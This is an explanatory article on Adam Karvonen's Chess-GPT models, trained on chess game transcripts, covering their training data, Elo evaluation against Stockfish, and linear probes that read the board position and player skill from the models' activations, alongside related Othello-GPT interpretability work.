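# Chess-GPT: Adam Karvonen's small language models trained on chess game transcripts

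## The question Chess-GPT was built to answer

Chess-GPT is a pair of small language models that Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, trained on written records of chess games in late 2023 and early 2024. The models have 25 and 50 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and are much smaller than any commercial chatbot. Karvonen trained them only to predict the next character of a game record. They were never given the rules of chess or shown a board, but they learned to play at a chess rating of roughly 1300 to 1500. Karvonen wanted to know whether a network that has seen only strings of moves computes where the pieces are or relies on patterns in the text.

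Karvonen began the work as a Christmas-break project. He published the first results on 3 January 2024 in a blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, which covered the training and the first readings of the models' internal state. He ran out of time to check whether the models use the information he had found there, so he tested this in a second post in March 2024, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*. He then wrote the work up as a paper, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), which the Conference on Language Modeling accepted. The similarly named ChessGPT is a different model that Feng and colleagues trained on both chess games and ordinary text about chess (*ChessGPT*, 2023).

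### What the models read and compute

A language model takes a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that, on real sequences, the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. In Chess-GPT a token is a single character, and the text is in Portable Game Notation (PGN), the standard format for recording chess games. The record "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" means that White moved a pawn to e4, Black moved a pawn to e5, and White moved a knight to f3. After "1.e4 e5 2.N" a good predictor puts most of its probability on "f", because the knight usually goes to f3.

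PGN records moves but not positions. "Nf3" gives the piece and the square where it lands, but not the square it came from. A person following a game on paper has to track the position on a board or in their head, and a program that predicts legal moves forty turns into an unfamiliar game needs some substitute for this tracking.

Both versions of Chess-GPT are transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, 512 of them in Chess-GPT, and passes the list through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads add information from earlier tokens to the list, then a small feed-forward network processes the result and adds its output. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step converts it into probabilities for the next token. The numbers at any intermediate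 stage are the model's activations, and they must contain whatever information about the game the network has computed by that stage.

A linear probe tests whether the board position can be read from a network's activations. It multiplies the activations x by a table of weights W to get a score for each possible answer (for instance "empty", "white pawn" or "black king" for a given square), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p = softmax(Wx). Researchers fit W on games where the right answers are known, then test it on other games. Because the probe can only weigh and add, it has little capacity to reconstruct a chess position by itself, so a high score suggests that the network has already computed the position. A non-linear probe, which is itself a small neural network, can detect more but may do part of the computation. As a check, researchers also probe an untrained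 network of the same shape with random weights, since even its activations retain some information about the moves.

Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings gives their expected scores. If d is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, the player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. Stockfish is a chess engine with adjustable strength, and Karvonen used its weakest setting, level 0 of version 16, as a benchmark of about 1300 Elo.

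### Surface statistics or a model of the world

The experiment is part of an older argument about whether language models learn more than patterns in text. Karvonen cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, for the view that these systems' apparent competence is deceptive and comes largely from surface statistics, meaning a long list of correlations between words with no representation of whatever produced the text. For the opposing view he cites Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), which describes growing evidence that models develop internal representations of the world "to some extent". Bowman's examples include representations of where objects are in a story, which the model updates as the story goes on. The difference matters in unfamiliar cases, where correlations learned from old data may fail but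 a working model of the situation could still give the right answer.

Talking to a model is a poor way to settle this question. Critics of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, asked it when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and it gave a date. Karvonen offers another explanation in his second post, which is that the model was predicting how a piece of internet text would continue, and a nonsense question in such a text tends to get a nonsense answer. If so, the reply is weak evidence about what the model represents.

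Chess allows a sharper test because a list of moves fixes the position exactly, so a program can check every claim about a model's internal board. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark built on this property, makes the same point. Whether a model represents the board internally is also an easier question than whether it understands anything in the human sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts strong evidence that language models build structured internal representations but holds that these do not settle the question of understanding.

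### A text model that could play chess

Karvonen names two things that led him to start the project. The first was a social media thread of 18 September 2023, in which Slatton (2023) reported that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a new OpenAI model made to continue and write text, played chess at about 1800 Elo. Slatton had earlier described the board to GPT-4 and asked it to reason step by step, and it had lost badly to an engine that looks one move ahead. He gave the new model only a PGN-style record that imitated a grandmaster game. It beat a Stockfish setting that he put at 1700 Elo and lost to one he put at 2000. A handful of games is weak evidence for a rating, but a reply in the thread reported 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, in which 99.7% of the model's roughly 8,000 moves were legal.

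Four days later, Carlini (2023) reported two tests of the model in *Playing chess with large language models*. In the first, Carlini gave it the opening moves of the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king on move two, and it replied with the same bad king move. People tend to answer the joke this way, and Carlini took the reply as a sign that the model continues the text rather than playing to win. In the second, Carlini gave it chess puzzles in two forms, one with the moves of the real game and the other with an absurd but legal sequence leading to the same position. The model solved only about half as many in the second form. The odd moves may have made the text look like a game between weak players, which the model continued accordingly, or they may have disrupted its internal record of the board. Carlini could not tell which, and outsiders had no access to the model's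 activations.

They also did not know how much chess was in the model's training data. OpenAI later disclosed that GPT-4's training data included PGN games, restricted to players rated 1800 or higher (quoted in Willison, 2024). This makes a related model's skill less mysterious but does not explain how it works. Researchers could inspect a small model with public data and open weights in ways they could not inspect OpenAI's.

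### Chess models before Chess-GPT

Before Chess-GPT, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) had trained a language model on chess moves in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. It had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 model and was trained from scratch on 200,000 games. Their notation gave the starting and landing squares of each move, so White's knight move above becomes "g1f3". This let them test the model without a probe. They gave it the beginning of a game followed by a starting square, say f1 with a bishop on it, and checked which landing square it ranked first. A square that no bishop could reach from f1 would suggest that the model had failed to track the piece.

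On 1,000 test positions, the model named a legal landing square 97.7% of the time. With only 15,000 training games, the figure fell to 74.0%, an early sign that the amount of data matters a lot. In a variant, Toshniwal and colleagues inserted the type of the moving piece into some of the training moves, so they could ask the model where, for instance, a knight stood. Its answers were almost always right. These results come only from the model's outputs, so they make it likely that the model tracks the board internally but don't show what form the tracking takes or where in the network it happens.

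### Othello-GPT

Karvonen's second motivation was a study that did look inside its model. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea from the earlier chess work to Othello, a simpler game. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. The list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied, but the colours are much harder to work out because one disc can change colour many times.

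The model, Othello-GPT, had eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, and it saw only the sequence of squares played. Its main training set was 20 million synthetic games in which a program picked legal moves at random. (Karvonen's paper gives 16 million; his first post has the correct figure.) After training, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible first moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on the test games was still only 0.02%.

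They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use a weighted sum of the model's activations, had error rates above 20% at every layer, not much better than on a randomised model. Non-linear probes got the error down to 1.7%. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers altered its activations step by step until the probe classified the disc on one square as the opposite colour, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. On average, the predictions wrongly included or left out 0.12 moves per position, against 2.68 without the alteration. This showed that the model represented the board and used it to predict moves, but apparently in a form that linear probes could not recover.

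Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the trouble lay in the labels. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players in turn, and its activations record whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Consider a black disc that stays untouched for two moves, and suppose that the activations store its owner as +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours":

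| Moment | Player to move | Label by colour | Label by owner | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before move 21 | Black | black | mine | +1 |
| Before move 22 | White | black | yours | −1 |

The stored value has flipped although the disc has not changed. A white disc on the same square would give −1 and then +1. Both colours therefore produce both values over successive moves, so a linear probe trained to classify discs as black or white at every move cannot separate them with any fixed weight on the stored value. A non-linear probe can combine the value with whose turn it is, which would explain its success. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", the classification is easy for a linear probe. In the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, this change raised the linear probe's best accuracy from 75% to 99.6%.

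It also made editing simpler. Adding a single vector to the residual stream at each layer flipped a disc as effectively as the earlier, more laborious method, with 0.10 errors per position. Late in the game, however, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, so the model may have more than one way to make a prediction. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the basic result beyond the original network in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

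### The gap that Karvonen saw

These clean results came from a model trained on random games. Li and colleagues had also trained a model on games between human players, and Karvonen's view that the same techniques gave poor results there is a little harsh. The non-linear probe's best error on the human-game model was 9.4%, or about six wrong squares per board, which is far worse than the 1.7% on the random-game model but far better than the roughly 25% on a randomised one. The human-game model proposed an illegal move 5.17% of the time. Nanda and colleagues worked only with the random-game model, so their paper did not show whether the "mine" and "yours" labels would have helped with human games.

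This seriously limited what researchers could learn from Othello-GPT about ordinary language models, because people do not write by choosing at random among all permissible continuations. Karvonen gave the example of computer code, where nobody can produce a training set by sampling uniformly from the tree of all possible programs. If internal models of the world form only when training data is sampled this way, Othello-GPT has little bearing on systems trained on human text.

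Karvonen guessed that the cause was too little data. He gives the size of the human collection as 132,921 games, which counts only the larger of the two sources that Li and colleagues combined. The other source added 7,605 games. After they set aside a fifth of the total for validation, about 112,000 games remained for training. The synthetic set had nearly 180 times that number.

Another possible cause was how the moves in the games were chosen. When every legal move is equally likely, a model predicts best by working out exactly which moves are legal, which requires an accurate representation of the board. Human players choose from a much narrower range of sensible moves, so a model might predict them fairly well from familiar patterns and an incomplete representation of the board. In that case, training on more human games would not necessarily help.

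Karvonen could test the guess with chess because billions of human games are available online, and he downloaded 16 million of them. The comparison is not clean, because it changes the game as well as the amount of data. But finding an accurate representation of the board in a model trained on human chess games would at least show that training on random play is not required. Human games, unlike random ones, also have players of varying strength. The PGN text that Chess-GPT reads does not include their ratings, but a model that could estimate them from the moves would predict the next move better, so Karvonen also looked for this estimate in the activations.

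## Training the models and measuring how well they play

To test his guess that there had been too few human Othello games, Karvonen needed a much larger collection of human games. Lichess, a free chess website, publishes the games its users play, and he took 16,492,151 of them from June 2016 and May 2017. They come to about 6.5 billion characters, or 393 per game. He did not select for playing strength. According to his paper, the average rating is 1690, and most games are between 1550 and 1900.

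He also made a second set without human players. Karvonen had Stockfish, set to 3200 Elo, play 5 million games as White against settings between 1300 and 3200. He hoped that a model would learn more from superhuman play than from amateur games. The two models in the paper learned only from the Lichess games, but he trained others on the Stockfish games and on various mixtures, and released these datasets:

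| Dataset | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Lichess, 6 GB | 16.5 million games, June 2016 and May 2017 | Main training set |
| Lichess, 9 GB | Games from July and August 2017 | A larger sample of human play |
| Lichess above 1800 | About 4 GB of games with White rated over 1800 | Learning from stronger players, as in OpenAI's filter for GPT-4 |
| Stockfish | 4.5 GB of engine games | Learning from superhuman play |
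| Half and half | Stockfish games and Lichess games above 1800 | Combining the two |
| Lichess with results | The result comes before the first move | Prompting the model to play a game that White wins |
| Lichess by rating band | At most 200,000 games per 100-point band | A more even spread of skill |
| Lichess, 100 MB | 300,000 games, January 2016 | Training probes on separate games |

A model trained to predict the next part of a game record will imitate weak players as readily as strong ones. The dataset that includes game results addresses this problem. If a record starts with "1-0", the notation for a White win, the most likely continuation is a game in which White plays well enough to win.

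### From characters to training blocks

The models' vocabulary has 32 characters: the ten digits, the letters a to h for the files of the board, five piece letters, the O used in castling, and eight other symbols, including the space. To play "Nf3", the model therefore predicts three characters in a row, then the space that ends the move.

Most language models use a tokeniser that merges common letter combinations into single tokens, which shortens the text. It would have shortened chess records only a little. Karvonen found that GPT-3.5's tokens for PGN text averaged only slightly more than one character, not counting spaces. A standard vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would also have required about 25.7 million parameters (50,257 × 512), because each token needs its own list of 512 numbers. That is more than the smaller model has in total.

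Karvonen cut the text into blocks of 1,024 characters, each covering two or three average games. The model reads the first 1,023 characters and predicts the next character at every position. Each block begins with ";1.", where the semicolon marks the start of a game, so it always includes the opening moves of its first game, which the model needs to work out the position. Karvonen also trained a model on blocks that started at random points, usually in the middle of a game. That model still learned to play, perhaps because most of its blocks also contained the beginning of a later game. The released models work less well without the semicolon, according to a note in Karvonen's code repository *chess_llm_interpretability*.

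### The networks and the cost of training them

Karvonen first considered adapting an existing model with 3 or 7 billion parameters, but gave this up almost immediately because of the cost. He then trained two new networks, one with 8 layers and one with 16, using nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's compact public program for training GPT-style models. Both networks have a residual stream of 512 numbers and eight attention heads per layer.

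The 8-layer model has about 25 million weights and the 16-layer model has about 50 million. In each layer, the attention heads use four tables of 512 × 512 weights. Three prepare the information that passes between tokens, and the fourth combines the results. The feed-forward network expands the 512 numbers representing each token to 2,048 and shrinks them back to 512, which takes another 8 × 512 × 512 weights. Each layer therefore has about 12 × 512 × 512 = 3.15 million weights. The 32-character vocabulary adds only 32 × 512 = 16,384.

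Karvonen reports training both models with the same settings. At each step the program processed 100 blocks and adjusted the weights using AdamW, a standard optimisation method, with its two averaging parameters set to 0.9 and 0.95. The learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments, fell along a cosine curve from 0.0003 to 0.00003. A weight decay of 0.1 kept the weights from growing too large. He did not use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce memorisation.

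Training ran for 600,000 steps. Each step processed 100 × 1,023 characters, for a total of 61.4 billion, or about 9.5 passes over the Lichess text. The smaller model took 72 hours on one RTX 3090, a graphics card made for gaming. The larger model took 38 hours on four of these cards, or 152 card-hours.

The first post describes a 50-million-parameter model that trained on 5 million games and played at about 1300 Elo after one day of training on four GPUs. The Stockfish set is also 5 million games, but the larger model in the paper learned from more than three times as many, so it may not be the model in the post.

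### How a test game works

In a test game, the program gives the model the record so far, ending with the next move number and a full stop. The model generates characters until it produces a space. If the result is a legal move, the program plays it, gets a reply from Stockfish and adds both moves to the record.

The scores depend on how illegal moves are handled. A public copy of Karvonen's evaluation script, which another user adapted to test a different type of network, gives the model five attempts at each move. On the first attempt the model picks the most probable character almost every time, and later attempts are more random. The script does not add illegal moves to the record. The model loses the game if all five attempts fail, or if it writes a result instead of a move, even a win for its own side.

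An occasional illegal move therefore does not lower the model's win rate, so the win rate has to be read alongside the share of moves that were legal. That share was 99.6% for the 8-layer model, 99.8% for the 16-layer model and 0% for a randomised model. Even at the trained models' low error rates, illegal moves add up over a game. If errors were independent, about 15% of the smaller model's 40-move games would contain at least one, and about 8% of the larger model's. If the first illegal move ended the game, both models would probably score lower.

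### From win rate to Elo

The 8-layer model scored 46% against Stockfish level 0, and the 16-layer model scored 64%. The larger model also scored higher against the other Stockfish levels Karvonen tested. Both models trained on the same games for the same number of passes, so the difference comes from the extra layers and the computation they require.

The Elo formula, solved for the rating difference, turns a score p into points above or below the opponent:

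difference = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

For the 8-layer model this gives 400 × log10(0.46 / 0.54) = −28, and for the 16-layer model 400 × log10(0.64 / 0.36) = +100. If level 0 is rated 1300, the models play at about 1270 and 1400. The paper's tests used 1,000 games, so chance alone gives a margin of error of roughly 22 points either way. The margin is closer to 70 for the first post, which used 100 games. The scores also depend on how Stockfish's search is limited. The same models scored 49.6% and 69.6% in a later experiment that limited the number of positions searched instead of the time.

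The posts give rounder and higher figures. The first post reports a strength of 1300 after one day of training. Karvonen wrote that one model reached 1500 after training for "a few more days", and *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* gives the same figure for the best model. Neither post identifies the games the 1500 model was trained on, but it could plausibly be a model trained on Stockfish games. In a forum discussion of the first post, Karvonen, writing as karvonenadam, said that the model trained only on Stockfish games had tested 100 to 200 points higher. Added to the larger Lichess model's 1400, this gives 1500 to 1600.

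Karvonen gave two reasons to be careful with that advantage. The model had learned from Stockfish's games and then played against Stockfish, so its opponent's style was familiar. He had also included a few games between Stockfish and a program that moves at random, hoping to make the model more robust, and these may have prepared it for a weak opponent's strange moves. A further reason is that the model plays White in the evaluation script. The 3200-rated engine also played White in every ordinary game of the Stockfish set, so the model only had to continue as the stronger player. A match against humans or a different engine would show how much of the advantage is general chess strength.

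### The opponent's rating

All these ratings assume that Stockfish level 0 is rated 1300. Stockfish's developers had rated this level at 1320, but their tests allowed 120 seconds per move. That was impractical for tens of thousands of games, so Karvonen allowed 0.1 seconds per move.

To see how much difference this makes, Karvonen had level 0 play as White at 0.1 seconds per move against itself, with 1,000 games at each of three time limits for Black. White scored 51% when Black also had 0.1 seconds per move, and 45% when Black had either 1 or 10 seconds. Increasing Black's time from 1 to 10 seconds made no visible difference, so 120 seconds would probably not add much either. A 45% score corresponds to a deficit of 35 rating points, and subtracting 35 from 1320 gives 1285, so 1300 is a fair approximation. The 51% score also suggests that playing White is worth little at this level.

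The same would not hold for stronger settings. In the forum discussion, Karvonen reported two matches of 5,000 games each at 0.01 seconds per move, between levels whose official ratings differ by about 300 points. A gap of that size predicts a score of 85% for the stronger level. Level 2 came close, scoring 81.2% against level 0, but level 15 scored only 65.5% against level 9, which implies a gap of about 110 points. Reducing the search time weakens strong settings more than weak ones. The official ratings therefore cannot be used to convert results against stronger settings, such as Chess-GPT's against level 9, into a rating.

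Chess-GPT's estimated rating is also on a different scale from the ratings of the players in its training games. Karvonen notes in a footnote to the first post that Lichess ratings appear to run high, and that many players put the difference from other sites at a few hundred points. The larger model's 1400 and the training set's average of 1690 therefore don't establish a 290-point difference in playing strength.

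### Games that never finished

An error in Karvonen's first chart of results made the model look better than it was. The game record exceeds the model's input limit after about 180 moves, counting both sides, and the analysis code counted every game still in progress at that point as a draw. Karvonen investigated after noticing an unusually high number of draws against levels 5 to 9.

He then had Stockfish evaluate the final position of each unfinished game. If one side was ahead by more than 100 centipawns (one pawn), he counted the game as a win for that side, and he left the rest as draws. By this count, Stockfish had won 77% of the unfinished games. The model had received half a point for each unfinished game, but its average should have been at most 0.23 points, even if it had won all the games Stockfish didn't. Karvonen replaced the chart and noted that the correction did not change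 the model's Elo rating.

The paper uses the same method and stops games at 90 turns. Games could run longer if the program dropped the beginning of the record, but the model would then lack the full list of moves that led to the position. Stopping early also means the model doesn't have to convert a winning position into checkmate, a separate skill that weak players often lack.

### New games or remembered ones

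A model that had memorised its training games could also produce legal and sensible moves. Karvonen checked for this by comparing 100 of the model's games with the training set. By the tenth turn, none of them matched any game in it. The notebook in *chess_llm_interpretability* compares the first 20 moves (ten by each side) of 100 games by the 8-layer model with the start of each of the 16.5 million Lichess games.

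This rules out the simplest form of memorisation, replaying a stored game from beginning to end. With no matches in 100 games, the true share of games that still follow a training game at that point is probably below 3%. The models are also too small to copy all their training text, which has about 130 characters for every parameter of the larger model and about 260 for every parameter of the smaller.

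The check leaves other possibilities open. A new game can still contain familiar positions, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. Stockfish also chose half of the moves, and one odd reply from a weak opponent can make a game unique. Most importantly, a model could handle a new game by combining familiar fragments, such as common replies to a particular check, without representing the whole board. The results do show that the models make legal moves in games they have not seen, which is the behaviour to be explained.

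### The release and later chess models

Karvonen released the trained models, all the datasets, the training curves, and the code for training, evaluation, probes and interventions. Experiments on the models' activations need less than 1 GB of graphics memory. He also fine-tuned GPT-2 on an equal mixture of web text and chess games, and it learned to play chess while still producing plausible prose.

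Later projects reused parts of this design. The user who adapted the evaluation script was testing Mamba, an architecture without attention heads, and scored games that reached the move limit as losses. Gouverneur used nanoGPT, 16 million Lichess games and the same width and layer counts, but made each move a single token. This increased the vocabulary to about 1,855 tokens and added just under a million parameters, but the model no longer has to learn how to spell a move. A window of 256 tokens holds about 85 full moves.

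*chessLLM* also uses single characters as tokens and has 94.4 million parameters, nearly twice as many as the larger Chess-GPT. It still outputs illegal moves, more often as games get longer or more unusual, and sometimes ends a game too early. Like Chess-GPT, it needs the full list of moves and cannot start from a board position alone.

Models that receive the position directly, and so don't have to reconstruct it from a list of moves, can play far better. Transformers with up to 270 million parameters, trained on positions from 10 million Lichess games, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against human players without searching ahead. But they were also larger than Chess-GPT and learned from Stockfish's evaluation of every legal move instead of from the moves people chose, so the gap of well over 1,000 points can't be attributed to the difference in input alone.

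General-purpose language models vary widely at chess. By Karvonen's comparison, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was about 300 points stronger than his best model, but many newer models play weakly. The top model in a 2026 ranking based on complete games, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was rated only 1149, partly because such models lose track of the board and forfeit games through illegal moves. That rating is on a different scale from Chess-GPT's 1400. Epoch AI (2025) gave models chess puzzle positions described in words, and in December 2025 the best model solved fewer than 40%. Neither the ranking nor the puzzle test includes the strongest models of late 2026.

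## Reading the board and the players' skill from the activations

To test whether Chess-GPT computes the board position when it makes legal moves, Karvonen trained linear probes to predict the position from the model's residual stream and compared the predictions with the real positions.

### How the board probe works

Each probe reads one square at one layer. Its table of weights W has a row for each of the 512 activations that leave the layer, a₁ to a₅₁₂, and a column for each of the 13 things the square can contain: nothing, one of six white pieces or one of six black pieces. The score and probability of content k are:

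score(k) = a₁W₁ₖ + a₂W₂ₖ + … + a₅₁₂W₅₁₂ₖ

p(k) = exp(score(k)) / (sum of exp(score) over all 13 possibilities)

Each probe's answer is the content with the highest predicted probability for its square. A whole board takes 64 probes, with 64 × 512 × 13 = 425,984 weights in total. Karvonen trained a new set for every layer and left the language model unchanged. He fitted the probes in five passes over 10,000 games from outside the language model's training data and tested them on another 10,000.

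The model produces activations at every character of a game record, so Karvonen had to choose where to read them. For White's turns he used the full stop after the move number, as at the end of "1.e4 e5 2.". By then the text contains every move that led to the position, and the model needs the state of the board to predict the next character, which begins White's move. For Black's turns he used the space after White's move.

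White's and Black's turns need separate probes because, as in Othello-GPT, the activations record whether a piece belongs to the player about to move. At the full stop that player is always White, so "mine" and "white" refer to the same pieces. Karvonen also trained a single set of probes on both players' turns with the labels "white" and "black", and it classified only 86% of squares correctly. It probably reached even that figure because an empty square has the same label whoever is to move, and some squares nearly always hold pieces of one colour.

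### Accuracy and the untrained baseline

At the best layer of each model, the probes gave these results:

| Model | Squares correct | Average wrong squares per board |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 0.26 |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 0.58 |
| 16 layers, randomised | 74.7% | 16.2 |
| 8 layers, randomised | 75.0% | 16.0 |

The first post's headline figure of 99.2% came from a 16-layer model trained on Stockfish games. The Lichess models in that post scored 98.0% and 98.6%, and the randomised models scored about 71%. Karvonen reran some experiments with larger samples for the paper. The randomised models' scores also rose in the paper, by about four points, so its higher figures may partly reflect a change in the test.

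A score of 75% from an untrained network is unimpressive because much of a chessboard is easy to guess. Half the squares are empty at the start and every capture empties another, so a probe that always predicted "empty" would score 61% after seven captures. Many pieces also stay on their starting squares for a long time. Since even an untrained network's activations retain some information about the moves, a probe can probably estimate how far the game has gone and adjust its predictions to match.

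Scores for individual pieces show the difference better. The F1 score combines precision (how often the probe is right when it reports a piece) with recall (how many of the real pieces it finds), and 1 is perfect. These are some of the scores in Karvonen's paper:

| Content of the square | 8 layers, trained | 16 layers, trained | 8 layers, randomised | 16 layers, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
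| Empty | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.821 | 0.818 |
| Own king | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.684 | 0.644 |
| Own queen | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.569 | 0.570 |
| Opponent's rook | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.638 | 0.647 |
| Opponent's knight | 0.986 | 0.993 | 0.494 | 0.473 |
| Opponent's bishop | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.480 | 0.480 |

The randomised models do worst on bishops and knights, which tend to leave their starting squares early and can go to many places. The trained models do almost as well on these pieces as on empty squares. The notation helps locate the piece that has just moved, but "Nxf3" does not name the captured piece, and the notation for castling does not mention the rook. A weighted sum of the characters in the game record could not track all these changes, so the network must have computed most of the board position before the probe reads its activations.

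### From squares to whole boards

A commenter in the forum discussion of the first post objected that getting 99.2% of squares right is compatible with getting only half of all positions right. This is possible. With an error rate of 0.8% per square, the average board has 64 × 0.008 = 0.51 errors. At most 51% of boards can contain an error, which happens when no board has more than one, so at least 49% must be completely right. If errors on different squares were independent, about 60% of boards (0.992^64) would be completely right.

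| Squares correct | Average errors per board | Boards fully right, at least | Boards fully right, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.1% (8 layers) | 0.58 | 42% | 56% |
| 99.2% (Stockfish-trained) | 0.51 | 49% | 60% |
| 99.6% (16 layers) | 0.26 | 74% | 77% |

If errors cluster on a few difficult boards, more boards are fully right than the last column shows. Some clustering is likely, because a network that misses a move will usually get two squares wrong, the one the piece left and the one it reached. Taj Gillin found a more extreme case in *ChessGPT* (2026), a personal project unrelated to the model of that name by Feng and colleagues. Gillin's probes usually reconstructed the position perfectly, but sometimes they missed, misplaced or replaced many pieces at once and even put white pawns on the first and eighth ranks, where no pawn can stand. Gillin's model was trained on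 only about 40,000 games, so it may fail this way more often than Chess-GPT.

The benchmark *Chess-World-Model* scores whole positions directly. Its networks read a list of moves and output 75 labels after each one. Sixty-four labels describe the squares, and the other 11 cover whose turn it is, castling rights, possible en passant captures and the move counters. An answer is correct only if all 75 labels are. The benchmark compares a transformer with three types of recurrent network, which carry a running state from one move to the next. All four were trained on the same 10 million Lichess games.

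At the largest size, 35 to 43 million parameters, all four types got between 99.95% and 99.99% of positions from human games exactly right. On random legal games cut to the same lengths, they got 96.6% to 99.0%. On the full-length random games, the best network got about 80%, and one that had scored 98.7% on the shortened games fell to 61%.

These networks had an easier task than Chess-GPT because they learned from the correct board after every move and their notation gives each move's starting square. Their scores therefore show what networks of about this size can compute when trained to do so, but can't be used to estimate how many boards Chess-GPT gets right. They also show that a network can score almost perfectly on human games and still make errors in unfamiliar positions. Karvonen's 99.6% was measured on human games, so it doesn't show how accurate Chess-GPT's internal board is on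 other kinds of games.

### Estimating the players' skill

Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's Lichess rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35, because earlier moves reveal little about skill. Its average error of 150 Elo points was less impressive than it first seemed, because a probe trained on a randomised model had an average error of 215.

Most ratings in the data lie between 1550 and 1900, so a probe that always guessed near the middle would seldom be far off. The task also required telling apart players of similar skill, such as those rated 1700 and 1900, which is hard to do from a single game. Comparing average errors could therefore show little of what the trained model had learned.

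Karvonen then excluded players with mid-range ratings and trained probes to separate those rated below 1550 from those above 2050. The probes classified 90.5% of players correctly on the 16-layer model and 88.6% on the 8-layer model, compared with 69.3% and 70.2% on randomised versions of the same models. In his first post, slightly different cut-offs had given 89% for the trained model and 66% for the randomised one. Because the two groups were at least 500 points apart, these results don't show that the models estimate ratings precisely.

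Karvonen acknowledged that the skill probe may detect a feature that is merely correlated with skill. For example, strong players choose different openings from weak ones, so a record of the opening would already help a classifier tell them apart. Predicting the next move also requires an estimate of how well the players are playing in the current game, rather than of their official ratings, so the model should represent a strong player having a bad day as weak.

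Karvonen was not very surprised to find the estimate. In 2017 OpenAI had trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and a linear probe with only 232 labelled examples could then classify the reviews as positive or negative better than any earlier system. As with player skill, nobody had labelled sentiment during the network's training, but it helped to predict the text.

### Where in the network the information appears

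The board is easiest to read three quarters of the way through each network, at layer 6 of 8 in the smaller model and layer 12 of 16 in the larger. In the first post's measurements, the board could be read with 98% accuracy by layer 5 of the smaller model, but not accurately until layer 11 of the larger one. The larger model took about twice as many layers to reach a slightly more accurate board. Karvonen found this odd, because computing the position as early as possible would leave more layers for choosing a move.

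One possible explanation is that training rewards only the final prediction, so the model gains no advantage from completing the board before it is needed. Board accuracy then declines towards the output, where the model has to turn the activations into a probability for the next character and details of distant squares no longer matter much.

Linear probes predict player skill most accurately at the last layer. Karvonen hypothesises that the model computes the board and a range of possible moves in parallel with its skill estimate, which then influences the choice of move in the final layers. The probes' accuracy across layers fits this hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because a linear probe can find information at a layer even if the network doesn't use it there. Skill probes on the randomised baseline models also become more accurate at deeper layers, although those networks have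 learned nothing. This is unexplained, and part of the rise in the trained models may have the same cause.

### How a transformer could compute the board

A transformer can't easily update the board after each move, as a person following a game does, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. Suppose the board before move 20 is complete at layer 6. When the model processes move 21, it can use that board only from layer 7 onwards, too late to help build the new board in layers 1 to 6. The model must therefore work out each position from the moves and partly computed results, in a fixed number of steps however long the game is.

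Mei (2025), in *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, proposes an algorithm by which a GPT-2-style transformer trained on PGN records computes its linear representation of the board. Researchers have studied Othello-GPT's internals in more detail. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Karvonen and Can Rager concluded that the model probably tracks discs by combining many local rules, each tied to a small part of the board, rather than by a single compact procedure.

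One neuron, a single unit in a feed-forward network, follows a rule of this kind: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong, because occupied squares do not guarantee a capture, but later layers usually correct the mistake. Other neurons respond to patterns of discs that make a particular move legal.

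In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues, again including Karvonen, automated the search for such rules. They tried to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree that reaches each prediction after at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The rest may follow longer rules or take part in computations spread over many neurons.

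To test the rules, they picked a line of discs that makes a move legal and switched off the neurons that the trees had linked to it. For moves outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. When a different line made the same move legal, switching off the same neurons had this effect in only 0.76% of cases. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees predict, but the model usually has other ways to find the move.

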